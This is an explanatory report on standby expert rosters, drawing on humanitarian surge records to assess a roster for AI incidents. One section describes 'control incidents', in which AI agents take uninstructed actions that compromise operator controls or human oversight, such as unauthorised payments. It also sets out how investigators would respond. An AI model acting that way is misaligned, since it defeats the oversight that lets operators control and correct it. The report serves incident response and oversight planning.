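# Rapid-response rosters of experts for AI incidents

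## What a standby roster is and how a deployment works

A standby roster is a maintained list of people, vetted in advance, whom an organisation may ask to deploy when its own staff cannot handle a crisis. Members can decline, and the organisation may never call them. Humanitarian agencies have relied on such lists since at least the early 1990s, and governments and cyber defenders keep their own. Since 2025, people working on AI policy have proposed rosters for serious AI incidents, in which a developer, a government or an affected company may suddenly need a specialist it does not employ.

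### Rosters among the other forms of surge

Standby rosters are one form of what humanitarian workers call surge, which means quickly bringing in extra people, money or equipment when a crisis exceeds an organisation's existing capacity. *Humanitarian surge* (Timmins, Thomas and Kurkaa Bejarano, 2024), a review for the research group Humanitarian Outcomes, lists the forms surge takes. The forms that supply people differ mainly in how much the parties have agreed before the crisis begins.

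A standing team settles the most in advance, because an organisation pays its members all year to be available. Humanitarian specialists on such teams have long-term contracts but no long-term posting, and the contracts typically state how much of the year they will spend deployed, between 50% and 80% depending on the employer. Roster members have been selected and perhaps trained, but they hold other jobs, inside or outside the organisation, and may not be able to leave them in a given week. Some organisations call a roster a register, while others use one word for a list of their own staff and the other for a list of outsiders.

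An ad hoc secondment doesn't use a roster. When a major new crisis begins, as in Ukraine, agencies send staff who volunteer. This can be quick, but nobody has checked beforehand who would volunteer or what they can do.

Experts can also be borrowed from a standby partner, an organisation that keeps its own roster and lends people from it, usually at its own or its donor's cost. The requesting body is the agency, government or company that asks for and receives the expert. The UN's version dates from 1991, when the UN refugee agency asked for extra staff during the Iraq war and the Danish and Norwegian refugee councils and a Swedish civil-contingencies agency supplied them. Timmins and colleagues count 56 partners in the present network, with agreements covering 16 UN agencies.

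The same review covers advance contracts under logistics, because humanitarian agencies use them to buy goods. An agency agrees terms with a supplier early so that an emergency purchase does not have to wait for a tender. Organisations can also use advance contracts to engage experts. In a zero-hour arrangement, the expert and the organisation sign an appointment or contract beforehand, and the organisation pays only for the hours the expert works once called. This settles pay, liability and confidentiality in advance, but the expert may still be unavailable when called unless the contract also obliges them to come.

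### One deployment from application to debrief

The forms combine in practice. CANADEM, a Canadian non-profit founded in 1996, is a standby partner that lends experts from a roster. It states on its service page, *Rapid Expert Deployment*, that its experts can deploy in 48 to 72 hours. Two of the UN agencies that borrow from CANADEM have described the process from the borrower's side. The International Organization for Migration (IOM, 2023) has a guidance note with a checklist of who does what, and UNHCR, the refugee agency, advises its country offices on how to request experts.

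Candidates for CANADEM's standby roster submit an up-to-date CV, the UN's personal history form, their current location and availability, a medical clearance form, a passport scan and certificates from the UN's basic security course. CANADEM screens the candidates and says this early screening and paperwork allow it to send people within days of a formal request. Training varies a good deal between partners, so members of different rosters may not be equally prepared. According to IOM in January 2023, the Danish Refugee Council put all of its roughly 440 active members through a recruitment process and an induction course. CANADEM's general roster held more than 45,000 people at the time. CANADEM receives no core funding, so it presumably has to pay for keeping its roster up to date with money for particular programmes.

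People on a roster can be called up only after activation, a decision made by whoever holds that authority. For UNHCR, the usual grounds are an emergency the agency has declared, a high-risk rating, or a system-wide "scale-up" by the main humanitarian agencies, although headquarters can also request expertise it lacks for a strategic priority. An IOM country office has to show that it cannot fill the post at short notice, that nobody in-house has the right profile, or that it needs the person for only three to six months. Headquarters then reviews the request. The main funders of CANADEM's standby work are the Canadian and British foreign ministries, and funding for a deployment is generally limited to rapid-onset emergencies and decided case by case. CANADEM may therefore need one body to approve the need and another to approve the funding before it can send anyone at its donors' expense.

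Brokering a deployment means defining the job, finding a match, agreeing terms and securing the person's release. The requesting office starts by writing terms of reference. UNHCR warns its offices against reusing standard job descriptions, because a specific and realistic request is more likely to find the right person. It also notes that a technical skill combined with a particular language can be very hard to find. On IOM's timetable, the partner has 48 hours to nominate candidates and send their CVs, and the country office has 72 hours from receiving them to choose. If both use all the time allowed, selection takes five days, and the visa and flight come after that.

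UNHCR tells its offices to expect to wait six to eight weeks, sometimes less, and to plan for other staffing in case the request fails. This doesn't necessarily contradict CANADEM's 72 hours, which is probably the time a chosen expert who is ready to go needs to leave. UNHCR's figure also covers the funding decision and the search. CANADEM's figure is an offer to clients and UNHCR's is planning advice, so neither is a measurement. The longer interval is the relevant one for a body in trouble.

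The paperwork does not cover the employer's release of the expert. IOM's checklist runs to step 25 without mentioning it, perhaps because the matter is between the expert, the employer and the standby partner. Yet a roster member with a job needs permission to deploy, and Timmins and colleagues report that managers are often reluctant to give it. The terms provide for the expert's pay but include nothing for the employer, who is left a person short.

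Once released, the expert signs an employment contract with CANADEM and a separate undertaking to IOM to follow the same rules as IOM's own staff. IOM directs the expert's daily work but is not the employer, and it needs CANADEM's consent to change the job significantly. IOM's general terms divide the remaining responsibilities as follows:

| Item | Who arranges it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and daily allowance | Standby partner | Standby partner |
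| Insurance, including war risk | Standby partner | Standby partner |
| Visa | Standby partner, with a letter from IOM if needed | Standby partner |
| Travel to and from the country | Standby partner | Standby partner |
| Housing | IOM office helps to find it | Standby partner |
| Travel within the country | IOM office | IOM office |
| Desk, laptop, email account, identity card | IOM office | IOM office |
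| Security evacuation | IOM and the UN security system | Standby partner |

As an exception, the UN agency can pay for a post under a reimbursable loan agreement if the partner has no donor for it. CANADEM describes itself in such cases as a "recruiter of last resort" for urgent posts that are hard to fill.

Timmins and colleagues found that remote deployment has become more common, either as a stopgap while a visa is pending or as a way for one person to support several places. The information-management organisation iMMAP has a roster of over 400 people who can work remotely or on site.

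An average CANADEM mission lasts three to six months. At the end, the expert hands over the work, with a written note if a successor is coming, and debriefs the host office. The IOM supervisor has two weeks to file a performance evaluation, which goes to the partner, and the partner holds its own debrief. The evaluation is the partner's main source of information about how its expert performed, so a late or overly polite one makes the next match worse.

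### AI incidents and control incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes or nearly causes harm. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with the US intelligence agencies, sorts AI failures into unintentional ones, such as data drift, user error and unauthorised decisions, and intentional ones, such as poisoned training data or the theft of a model. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is considering a similar division in its revised guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. A roster covering all of this would need several professions, because someone who can trace a stolen model may not be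 able to help with one that discriminates.

Much of the recent interest concerns a narrower event, the "SI control incident". NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined the term on 16 October 2026 in ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks by taking actions with little supervision. SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order tells US agencies to write instead of "AI", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The label does not indicate how capable a system is.

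National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out three conditions for a control incident. One or more agents take significant actions. The actions are "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any adversary directed them. And they compromise policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, that the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. The harm need not involve hacking. An agent can cause a control incident by making an unauthorised payment or operating machinery in ways its operator did not permit.

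If an outsider plants hidden instructions in a document that the agent reads, the agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, which puts them outside the definition. The same applies to a model with a deliberate backdoor. Responders may not know on the first day whether an adversary was behind an action, so a roster that could act only on a confirmed control incident would have to wait for a diagnosis before calling the experts able to make it. A looser trigger, such as a suspected AI incident, avoids this problem but causes some false alarms.

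### The work of an outside expert and the access it needs

After an incident, an outside expert might preserve evidence, diagnose the cause, assess what the model can do, advise on containment or check the fix. The agencies do not state what access each task requires, but the evidence they ask operators to keep suggests that experts would mainly need the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), the logs of what it did, and the staff who built and ran it.

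Preserving evidence comes first, because systems overwrite logs and engineers want to clean up. National Law Review lists what operators should keep: weights, checkpoints saved during training, the environments in which the agent ran, network logs, and actions the agent attempted but the system rejected. An expert can advise on this by telephone, without handling the weights, if staff will answer questions and do the copying.

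Logs and records of the model's reasoning may establish what happened, while a root-cause investigation is an inquiry into why the system behaved as it did. The October practices call for such an investigation. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) that operators should establish the original cause as well as close the vulnerability that the agent used. This is difficult because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, a problem that participants raised at a NIST workshop covered in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. One failed attempt to reproduce the behaviour therefore proves little, so an investigator would want to run the same model many times in the same environment, and perhaps compare earlier checkpoints. That requires access to the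 weights, or at least to a copy that the developer runs on the investigator's behalf.

Sometimes the cause lies with people. The co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the developer Anthropic had test machines connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while its models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Inspecting the models' weights would not reveal such a misunderstanding, so an investigator has to interview staff at both companies.

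To assess a model's capabilities, the expert has to run it and see whether it can repeat or exceed what it did in the incident. The publicly sold version may be useless for this. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes the cybersecurity agency as saying the practices are aimed particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". The expert needs the version involved in the incident, with the same safeguards switched off, though supervised use on the developer's own machines could be enough.

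Containment calls for speed more than depth. Disconnecting a single machine may not stop an agent that can reach many tools and connected services, so an adviser needs network logs, a list of the credentials the agent held and a way to reach the staff who can revoke them. The model's weights are of little use at this stage. One method in the October practices for checking a fix is to replay the recorded incident against the strengthened controls and see whether they would have caught it. This requires the logs and a working copy of the test environment. But if the developer claims to have retrained the behaviour out of the model, only tests on the retrained model can confirm it.

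IOM can give a borrowed expert a laptop, an email account and an identity card on arrival because it controls all three. After an AI incident, the requesting body may not control what the expert needs. When a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps, while the affected company holds the audit logs of its own systems, as the Mitiga executive points out in TechRadar. An expert called in by the affected company could start on those logs the same afternoon, without a visa or a flight, but could go no further until the developer agreed to open its records. The developer would be giving an outsider access to its most closely guarded property so that its own conduct could be examined.

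## What deployment records show

Operators of humanitarian and diplomatic rosters regularly publish how many experts they list and how many they send. The usual measure combining the two is the deployment rate, the share of listed people sent in a given period. Many operators publish the counts but not the rate. For salaried teams, the deployment rate is the share of working time that members spend deployed.

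### How many listed people go

RedR Australia, a charity that trains and lends humanitarian specialists, says on its website that it sends more than 100 experts a year from a roster of more than 1,000. That was true in the year to June 2024, when it deployed 126 experts from a roster of 1,230, or 10%, according to its *Annual Report FY24*. The regional totals of deployments also add up to 126, so the figure probably counts deployments rather than people. If some experts went more than once, the share of the roster sent was a little below 10%. The charity recruited 147 new members that year, more than it deployed.

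In the following year it sent 73. RedR Australia's *Annual Report FY25* describes a network of more than 1,000 professionals. More than 500 of them have completed their training and can leave at short notice. Those 73 were at most 7% of the network, or at most 15% of the ready group if they all came from it.

The drop probably had little to do with the people on the list. RedR's main contract with the Australian foreign ministry expired in June 2024, and another company, Tetra Tech, took over the programme and kept it on as a subcontractor. RedR's total income fell by 46%, from A$20.3 million to A$11.0 million, and its deployments fell by 42%. One year at one charity can't establish that funding determines the deployment rate, and some experts may have deployed through Tetra Tech instead. But RedR also reported worsening crises in the same year, so a lack of need is an unlikely explanation.

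The UN Development Programme (UNDP) had a similar deployment rate with a longer list. According to its *2017 Deployments for crisis preparedness, response and recovery*, UNDP had 2,404 vetted consultants on its expert roster and made 267 deployments from it, or 11%, which was a record for the roster. It also had 193 of its own staff on a separate surge list and made 62 staff deployments, or 32%.

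The numbers were much larger by 2020. UNDP's *Deployment mechanism* gives 847 deployments for that year: 741 consultants from its rosters, 42 staff, 33 experts from standby partners and 31 UN volunteers. The 741 consultants equal 31% of the 2,404 people listed in 2017, but the list had probably grown a good deal by 2020. UNDP gives a later, undated size of more than 6,500. If the roster had already reached that size in 2020, the rate was about 11% again.

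The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) also keeps an internal roster. Its *Standby Partnerships Report 2025* records 110 active members and 47 deployments through internal surge mechanisms. If all 47 came from the roster and nobody was deployed twice, 43% of members were deployed.

| Pool | Period | Listed | Deployments | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedR Australia, roster | Year to June 2024 | 1,230 | 126 | 10% |
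| RedR Australia, whole network | Year to June 2025 | Over 1,000 | 73 | 7% |
| RedR Australia, ready group | Year to June 2025 | Over 500 | 73 | 15% |
| UNDP, consultants | 2017 | 2,404 | 267 | 11% |
| UNDP, own staff | 2017 | 193 | 62 | 32% |
| UNHCR, own staff | 2025 | 110 | 47 | 43% |

Both agencies deployed their own staff at several times the rate of the outside experts. An agency can release its own employees and already pays their salaries, which may explain part of the gap. The staff lists are also much shorter and probably more up to date.

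Deployment rates also depend on how readily an operator adds names to its roster. CANADEM's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives a roster of 69,790 experts at the end of 2024, 4,283 more than a year earlier, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows further growth. In 2025, one of CANADEM's projects, a Canadian-funded rapid-deployment project, sent 14 people to support missions and police in Haiti and Ukraine, but a single project doesn't give an overall rate. CANADEM would have to send about 7,000 people a year to match RedR's 10%. A lower rate would reflect how easy the roster is to join more than how well CANADEM runs it.

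### People, assignments and days

Operators also count deployments differently. NORCAP, the Norwegian Refugee Council's deployment arm, had 540 experts on 599 assignments in 2025, according to NORCAP's *25 Achievements from 2025*, so treating each assignment as a separate person would overstate the number of experts by 11%. ZIF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) instead gives the peak number of civilian experts that ZIF, Germany's centre for peace operations, had abroad at one time during the year, which was 184. The number who served at some time during 2025 could be considerably higher.

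Standby partners provided UNHCR with 151 deployments in 2025, but 68 of those had begun in an earlier year. The other 83 are the relevant number for judging how often partners answered a new call. The 151 deployments came to 23,450 "working days", which UNHCR equates to 771 months. That is 30.4 days a month, so the count must include weekends, and the total equals about 64 people deployed all year. Each deployment counts as one regardless of length, though NORCAP's 35 averaged 240 days and the Veolia Foundation's two averaged 11.

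One supplier can make fewer deployments than another but provide more days of work, as happened at Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, where more than 700,000 Rohingya refugees arrived in 2017. The World Health Organization (WHO) staffed its emergency office there partly with borrowed experts. From December 2017 to February 2019, the office received 65 deployments involving 61 people, four of whom came twice. Standby partners supplied 22 of the deployments. The other 43 came through the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, whose members include universities, laboratories and public health institutes. Experts from the network stayed 40 days on average, while those from standby partners stayed 119. So the standby partners made a third of the deployments but supplied about 60% of the days.

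On average, about ten borrowed experts were in the office at once. The number peaked at 18 in May and July 2018, at least seven months after WHO took charge of coordinating the health response. WHO's figures don't include the date of each request, so the late peak could mean that experts were slow to arrive or that the office needed more of them later.

Of the 63 deployments for which WHO knew the person's nationality, 26 involved people from its European region and only one involved someone from its South-East Asia region, which includes Bangladesh. WHO had an outside consultant interview 41 people about the deployments, including 11 of the experts. All of them thought the borrowed staff had been pivotal, and some thought that people from the region would have adjusted more easily. They also reported unclear job descriptions and delays in getting laptops and email accounts, which a count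 of deployments would not show. The interviewees had all worked in the response or helped to arrange it, so the interviews did not include people who turned down a posting.

### Lists and salaried teams

The UN's Standby Team of Mediation Experts, whose members hold full-time contracts and advise on peace talks at 72 hours' notice or less, has a much higher deployment rate. In *The Evolution of the United Nations Standby Team of Mediation Experts*, Herrberg, Packer and Varela (2015) found that the team had grown from five to eight members in seven years and that its deployment rate had levelled off at about 50%. The rate was 36% in the first year, then 57%, 47% and 58%, though they warn that the underlying statistics are not fully conclusive. When they were not deployed, members wrote reports and advised remotely.

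The mediation team's 50% is a share of time, whereas RedR's 10% is a share of people. RedR Australia says a deployment usually lasts around six months, so its 126 deployments amount to about 63 years of work, or about 5% of the working time of 1,230 people. The share of the mediation team that deployed would probably be close to 100%, since each member presumably went somewhere during the year. The team's rate is therefore about ten times RedR's by either measure.

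Even then, the comparison is weak evidence of which arrangement works better, because undeployed time costs a different amount in each. Herrberg and colleagues put the mediation team's budget at about $2.8 million a year, including travel and management, or $350,000 for each of its eight members. Members spend half their time at a desk, where donors pay them to write reports and give remote advice. RedR members are undeployed 95% of the time and mostly work for somebody else then, so RedR has to pay only for vetting, training and keeping in touch. A 5% deployment rate would be extravagant for a salaried team, but it suits a roster because it leaves far more members available for the next crisis than if half were away.

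The mediation team's engagements rose from just over 40 in 2009 to 148 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Standby Team of Senior Mediation Advisers*. One cannot calculate a rate from these counts without knowing how long each engagement lasted. The 2015 tally of deployments by subject also includes work done from home.

### Estimating how many people could go

The number of people on a roster says how many the operator could ask. A simple estimate of how many it could send is:

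people who can be sent = number listed × share free × share released × share funded

Here "free" means having no commitment that would prevent the person from leaving, "released" means that any employer agrees, and "funded" means that somebody will pay. Take an invented roster of 200 AI specialists. Suppose that in a given week half of them are free, 40% could get their employer's release, and half have a funder:

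200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 people

This is right only if the three conditions are independent, so that free people are as likely as busy ones to have release and funding. In the invented roster, 100 people are free, 80 have release and 100 have funding. With those same shares, 80 people can go if the 80 with release are self-employed consultants who are also free and funded, but nobody can go if all 80 are busy that week. The remedy is to measure the share of free people who have release, and then the share of those who also have funding.

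A correct average can still be misleading when a response needs a particular skill. Suppose ten of the 200 can investigate root causes using a model's weights, and each has a 10% chance of being available. On average, one of them will be available. If their chances are independent, the probability that none is available is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If all ten work for one company that releases either everyone or no one, the average is still one, but that probability rises to 90%.

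RedR's lost contract similarly reduced the money for many members at once. A serious AI incident could also reduce release for many members at once, because other developers would want to know whether their own models might do the same thing, and they would ask the people on the roster.

### Whether a low rate is a failure

An organisation keeps a roster so that it has people to spare in a crisis, so UNDP's 11% does not necessarily mean that it vetted most of its consultants for nothing. A year in which it needed most of them would leave little margin. In Cox's Bazar, a pool of ten experts would have met the average need but been eight short at the peak.

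The case for keeping idle experts on a roster is stronger for rare specialisms. UNHCR received no mental health and psychosocial specialists from its standby partners in 2023 or 2024, then received seven deployments in 2025. Over the same two years, deployments of shelter and site planners fell from 51 to 22. A partner that dropped members who were rarely deployed would have lost its mental health specialists just before UNHCR wanted them.

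A high deployment rate is also a problem when there is only one person for each job. If requests arrive at random moments, someone who is away half the time will miss about half of them, while a specialist who is away 5% of the time will miss about one in twenty. Herrberg and colleagues report that the UN often sought mediators who were already deployed elsewhere.

But this defence holds only if the idle people could go when called. RedR describes only about half of its network as ready, and even they might not get leave from their employers. In 2025 UNHCR's standby partners failed to meet 12% of its requests, although one of them, CANADEM, had nearly 70,000 names. Six of the agency's 21 standby partnerships were inactive that year. A general shortage of names can hardly be the reason, though a shortage of people with a particular skill could be. Other possible reasons are a lack of funding,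 employers not releasing staff, and poor matching of people to requests, and a deployment rate can't be used to tell which is responsible.

Operators can also raise their deployment rate by sending people to do ordinary work. Of the deployments UNHCR received in 2025, 37% were for declared emergencies and 41% filled what it calls strategic gaps. The mediation team had also begun to cover vacancies, and Herrberg and colleagues worried that understaffed missions would treat it as free labour. Such postings keep people in practice but make them unavailable if an emergency comes.

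A low deployment rate alone is weak evidence that a roster is failing. It is much stronger evidence when requests also go unmet, because members are then idle while somebody is asking for help. A roster for AI incidents would hold specialists with unusual skills for events that may be rare, so it could be working well even if it deployed nobody for a year. Its operator could learn more by calling members without warning and asking who could start that week.

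### Requests, refusals and duplicate names

Published records are weakest on requests that were not filled. UNHCR's 12% is a useful measure of unmet demand, but the agency doesn't give the number of requests behind it. If the 83 new deployments were the 88% that partners met, there were about 94 requests, of which about 11 were not filled. The total would not include offices that never asked, perhaps because they could not wait the six to eight weeks that UNHCR tells them to expect.

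A count of deployments also omits people who declined an operator's request. An operator that found a volunteer on the first call and one that tried thirty people would both record one deployment. The reasons for the refusals would be very informative, since a roster whose members cannot get leave from work needs different changes from one whose members dislike the pay or the posting.

A deployment count also doesn't show whether the right person went. Herrberg and colleagues make this point about the mediators, whose advice may improve a negotiation that then fails for other reasons. Performance reviews may not show this either. Many of the people interviewed about Cox's Bazar thought WHO's standard evaluation form was little help in identifying successful deployments.

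Finally, the totals from different operators cannot be added together, because an expert may join several rosters, and a lender and a borrower may both report the same posting. UNHCR's 35 deployments from NORCAP, for example, are presumably also counted in NORCAP's 599 assignments. The overlap may not matter much for humanitarian work, where rosters hold tens of thousands of names. It could matter a lot for AI incidents if only a few dozen people outside the developers can do a particular job. Three rosters of 50 such people might hold 150 different experts or hardly more than 50, in which case all three operators would be calling mostly the same people in a crisis.

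## Interview studies on money and availability

The people who run, fund and borrow from rosters can partly explain why a request can fail even when a roster holds thousands of names, which deployment rates do not show. For the Humanitarian Outcomes review *Humanitarian surge: Stuck in a rut?*, Timmins and two colleagues interviewed 48 people from UN agencies, charities, the Red Cross and Red Crescent, governments and companies between October 2023 and February 2024. They also reviewed 121 documents.

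The review was also meant to include a quantitative analysis, but the researchers dropped it because organisations published too little data. Few agencies separate surge from the rest of their work, and those that publish figures use different measures. The review therefore gives several reasons for shortages without estimating how much each contributes.

The choice of interviewees also limits what the accounts can establish. The researchers found some of them through earlier interviewees (snowball sampling), and people tend to recommend colleagues who share their views. The researchers interviewed managers at NORCAP and the Danish Refugee Council, whose employers would benefit if donors spent more on rosters. Their categories of interviewee did not include experts who had turned down a posting, or outside employers who had refused to release an expert. People who handle requests every week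 can reliably describe how a request gets stuck, but they are much less reliable on how often money is the cause, and they can't establish whether an earlier arrival would have improved the response.

A second study, Smith's *Coordinating in crisis* (2025), reached many of the same conclusions. It drew on interviews and workshops held between August 2024 and March 2025 for ICVA, a network of more than 160 aid organisations, as well as evaluations of past emergencies and the unpublished procedures of six organisations. Smith found that the pool of available responders is "much smaller than it appears". His study is only partly independent of the earlier review, because he used that review as a source and the British foreign ministry funded both.

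### Approved requests that nobody funds

The standby partner usually pays for the expert it lends. According to WHO's *Standby partners' crucial role in emergency response* (2018), partners gave WHO about 213 months of work worth $4.2 million in 2016 and 223 months worth $3.35 million in 2017. That is roughly $20,000 a month in 2016 and $15,000 in 2017, so a six-month posting costs around $100,000.

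The body that approves a posting is therefore rarely the one that pays for it. In a UNHCR country office, the head of the office signs the request and headquarters passes it to standby partners. The partner must then find a suitable candidate and the money to send them, and UNHCR's *Requesting deployments from emergency standby partners* (2025) warns offices that a partner may have neither. Partners usually have their own geographic or thematic priorities, and a donor that wants to help one country may not pay for a posting in another. So a request can fail even when everyone agrees that the need is real and an expert is ready to leave.

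When a partner lacks funding, it can sometimes offer a reimbursable loan instead, but some partners cannot. The partner has to draw up a budget, the country office has to confirm it, and both have to sign an agreement. A reimbursable loan is of little use to an office that asked for a free expert because it had no money for staff. The same problem can arise during a posting, when the office wants an extension and the partner's funding has run out.

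One interviewee told Timmins and colleagues that standby partners are very attractive because UN agencies can have someone for a year at no charge. Free experts help agencies that are short of money, but they also encourage requests that partners cannot afford to meet and give agencies less reason to budget for emergency staff. An evaluation of UNFPA, the UN's population agency, found that the agency frequently relied on surge staff instead of securing money for the posts it needed.

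Some UN agencies turn to standby partners even when they have funds, because their own recruitment is too slow. A large AI developer that wanted outside help would probably also be able to pay but unable to hire quickly. A hospital or town council harmed by the developer's system might need a donor, and could have to wait for the donor's decision before anyone started work.

Donors also influence which emergencies partners respond to. Some expect partners to report what they are doing in every new crisis, which pushes partners towards the same places. One interviewee complained that rosters were all competing to staff the prominent emergency while places such as Haiti had too few staff.

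### Money for new emergencies

Timmins and colleagues trace much of the shortage to the way donors fund humanitarian work. Of the $32.8 billion that donors gave in 2022, 92% went to protracted crises, many of them decades old, which left about $2.6 billion for everything else. The largest source of quick money is the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, whose rapid-response window provided $374 million in 2023. Eight large international charities together held about $137 million in emergency funds, and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation allocated about $80 million. These sums total about $590 million, or under 2% of the previous year's humanitarian funding.

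Even that overstates what is available for experts, because these funds also have to pay for supplies and the rest of a response. But the 92% probably makes money look scarcer than it is. A new emergency can begin in a country that already has a long-running one, and aid workers there can switch to it if their donors allow. How much donors allow this matters more than how the crisis is classified, and the review has no figure for it.

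A fund can also be too restrictive to be useful. The British government had a Rapid Response Fund whose criteria were so rarely met that it went unused from 2015 to 2020, and then paid out three times in one year. A fund for AI incidents could have the same problem if it paid only for confirmed control incidents. Its managers could instead release enough money for a few days' work when an incident is suspected, and decide on the rest after the experts report.

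Preparation is even harder to fund. In 2021, 2.7% of crisis financing was money that donors had committed in advance, to be released when an agreed trigger was met. The Start Network, a group of aid organisations, ran a successful pilot of surge led by local organisations, but the pilot ended when its funding ended.

### Why listed people are not free

Many experts belong to more than one roster. Each operator counts them as available, but the first to call may get them, and the others may not find out until they call. Smith reports that agencies often struggle to mobilise qualified people because another agency has already deployed them. Timmins and colleagues heard that UN agencies sometimes ask different standby partners for the same people.

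Joining several rosters makes sense for the expert. On a roster that sends 10% of its members a year, the average member deploys once in ten years, so someone who wants to deploy more often will join others. This causes little trouble until a large crisis, when every operator calls the same experts at once.

Nobody seems to know how many experts are listed on more than one roster. Some big organisations cannot count their own members, because regional offices keep separate lists. One roster manager recalled that a request used to produce five good candidates, but five years later the manager had to ask ten people to get one. Double listing may explain some of that change, as may more emergencies or a preference for fewer postings. Operators could measure the overlap by comparing their lists, with members' permission.

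Requests have also become more specific. NORCAP and the Danish Refugee Council told the researchers that agencies now ask for specialists in fields such as energy, climate and inclusion, often with another requirement as well. Roster managers call these people "unicorns", such as an expert in working through local organisations who also has a background in health. Each added requirement shrinks the pool. If 5% of a roster of 1,000 people can plan a refugee camp and 10% speak Arabic, only about five can do both, assuming the two skills are unrelated, and all five may be busy.

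When nobody on the roster fits a request, some standby partners recruit someone new. This delays the deployment, but the new person may stay on the roster for later ones. Most operators decide which skills to keep on their rosters by watching what agencies ask for, which works badly when demand fluctuates. For example, experts in accountability to affected people were in demand for a time, but one standby partner then went four years without a request for one.

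Another option is to send someone who is good enough. One country director had asked for a food-aid specialist, received a livelihoods expert, and was now facing a possible famine. Technical skill alone can also be insufficient. Evaluations that the researchers read described highly qualified people who were less useful because they did not know how the organisation worked. An AI specialist sent to an unfamiliar developer could similarly lose days learning where it keeps its logs and who can grant access. Former employees would know this, but they may have shares in the company or friends on the team under investigation.

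Agencies with their own rosters often fill a post by taking someone from another crisis, a practice described in the review as "robbing Peter to pay Paul". The person's usual manager wants them back, so these postings tend to be short. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, sent people for two to three weeks at a time to help countries receiving refugees from Ukraine. Staff who came later for longer periods spent their first weeks finding out what their predecessors had agreed and with whom. An agency can therefore record several deployments but get less useful work than from one person who stayed.

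### Governments and offices that limit entry

An expert who is available and funded may still be unable to enter the country. Morocco limited the foreign help it accepted after its 2023 earthquake, and some search and rescue teams could not get in. That same year, Türkiye declined help from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières after an earthquake because the charity had not registered in advance with WHO's scheme for emergency medical teams. In the Middle East, agencies want Arabic speakers from the region but have great difficulty getting visas for some nationalities.

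When fighting spread in Sudan in April 2023, Médecins Sans Frontières got some staff into the country before entry restrictions took effect. Other organisations brought back Sudanese employees who had been working in crises abroad and needed no visa. Standby partners cannot always do the same, because some of their agreements with UN agencies bar experts from working for the agency in their home country.

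Remote experts don't have to cross a border, and in 2021, during the pandemic, 80% of deployments in the Asia-Pacific region were remote. But some people Timmins and colleagues interviewed doubted the quality of remote work, since a remote adviser sees only what the local team chooses to pass on. Tax and insurance rules also prevent some standby partners from employing people who work from home.

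The local office may be reluctant to accept help. Agencies classify emergencies by severity, and some country offices push for a lower classification to keep surge staff away. In-country staff complained that surge teams start projects and leave others to deal with the consequences. Smith found that experienced emergency leaders were more likely to ask for help and less experienced ones were more likely to resist it. If so, some of the offices that most need an expert never request one.

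After an AI incident, the developer often controls access. The Turkish case suggests that a roster operator should settle who gets access, and on what terms, before an incident occurs.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

The United States, the largest humanitarian donor, suspended much of its foreign aid in early 2025, and other large donors reduced theirs. In July, Congress allowed the administration to cancel $8 billion in foreign assistance, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council's *US foreign aid funding reversals a devastating blow for millions in need* (2025). Of the aid agencies ICVA surveyed that year, 54% had laid off staff, according to DevelopmentAid's *Aid cuts force humanitarian agencies worldwide to shed staff*. *Humanitarian year in review* (2025) describes organisations using up their reserves and failing to pay suppliers.

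Several of these organisations run rosters. In *Scoop*, an article for the news site Devex, Chase-Lubitz (2025) named the Danish and Norwegian refugee councils among those laying off staff in February. The Norwegian council, which runs NORCAP, received 77% of its project contributions in 2025 from donors outside Norway, including the United States. Its cash and short-term investments fell by 14% that year, after falling 7% in 2024, according to its *NRC annual accounts 2025*. The timing of donors' payments can also affect this balance, so the cuts may not explain the whole fall.

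NORCAP still had 540 experts on assignment during 2025, with 48 partner organisations. That is a large operation for a bad year, but one year's total does not show whether it had shrunk. The Danish Refugee Council made what it calls difficult organisational decisions in 2025, while still assisting 7.5 million people. Layoffs across an organisation are weak evidence about its roster, because managers may have protected the roster or cut it first.

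The information-management organisation iMMAP was more directly exposed. It became a standby partner in 2012 with support from USAID, the American aid agency, which the US government closed in 2025. If a roster depends on one donor and that donor withdraws, it has to find another or stop sending people, however many members it has. iMMAP does not state what share of the roster's costs USAID covered, so the size of the problem is unclear.

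Two smaller rosters, the Protection and Gender Standby Capacity Projects (ProCap and GenCap), are being reorganised. They lend senior advisers to humanitarian leaders. NORCAP and the UN's humanitarian coordination office run them jointly, and the projects raised money through an appeal to donors (ProCap and GenCap, 2023). NORCAP's job notice *Thematic Manager* describes a "transitional phase" until the end of 2026 and a role leading a "strategic realignment". The cuts are a plausible cause because the projects depend on appeals, but the notice doesn't attribute the reorganisation to them.

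RedR Australia's troubles had a different cause, the loss of its main contract months before the American suspension. CANADEM's roster kept growing through 2025, but this does not rule out a shortage of funding, since people who have lost their jobs may be especially keen to join a roster.

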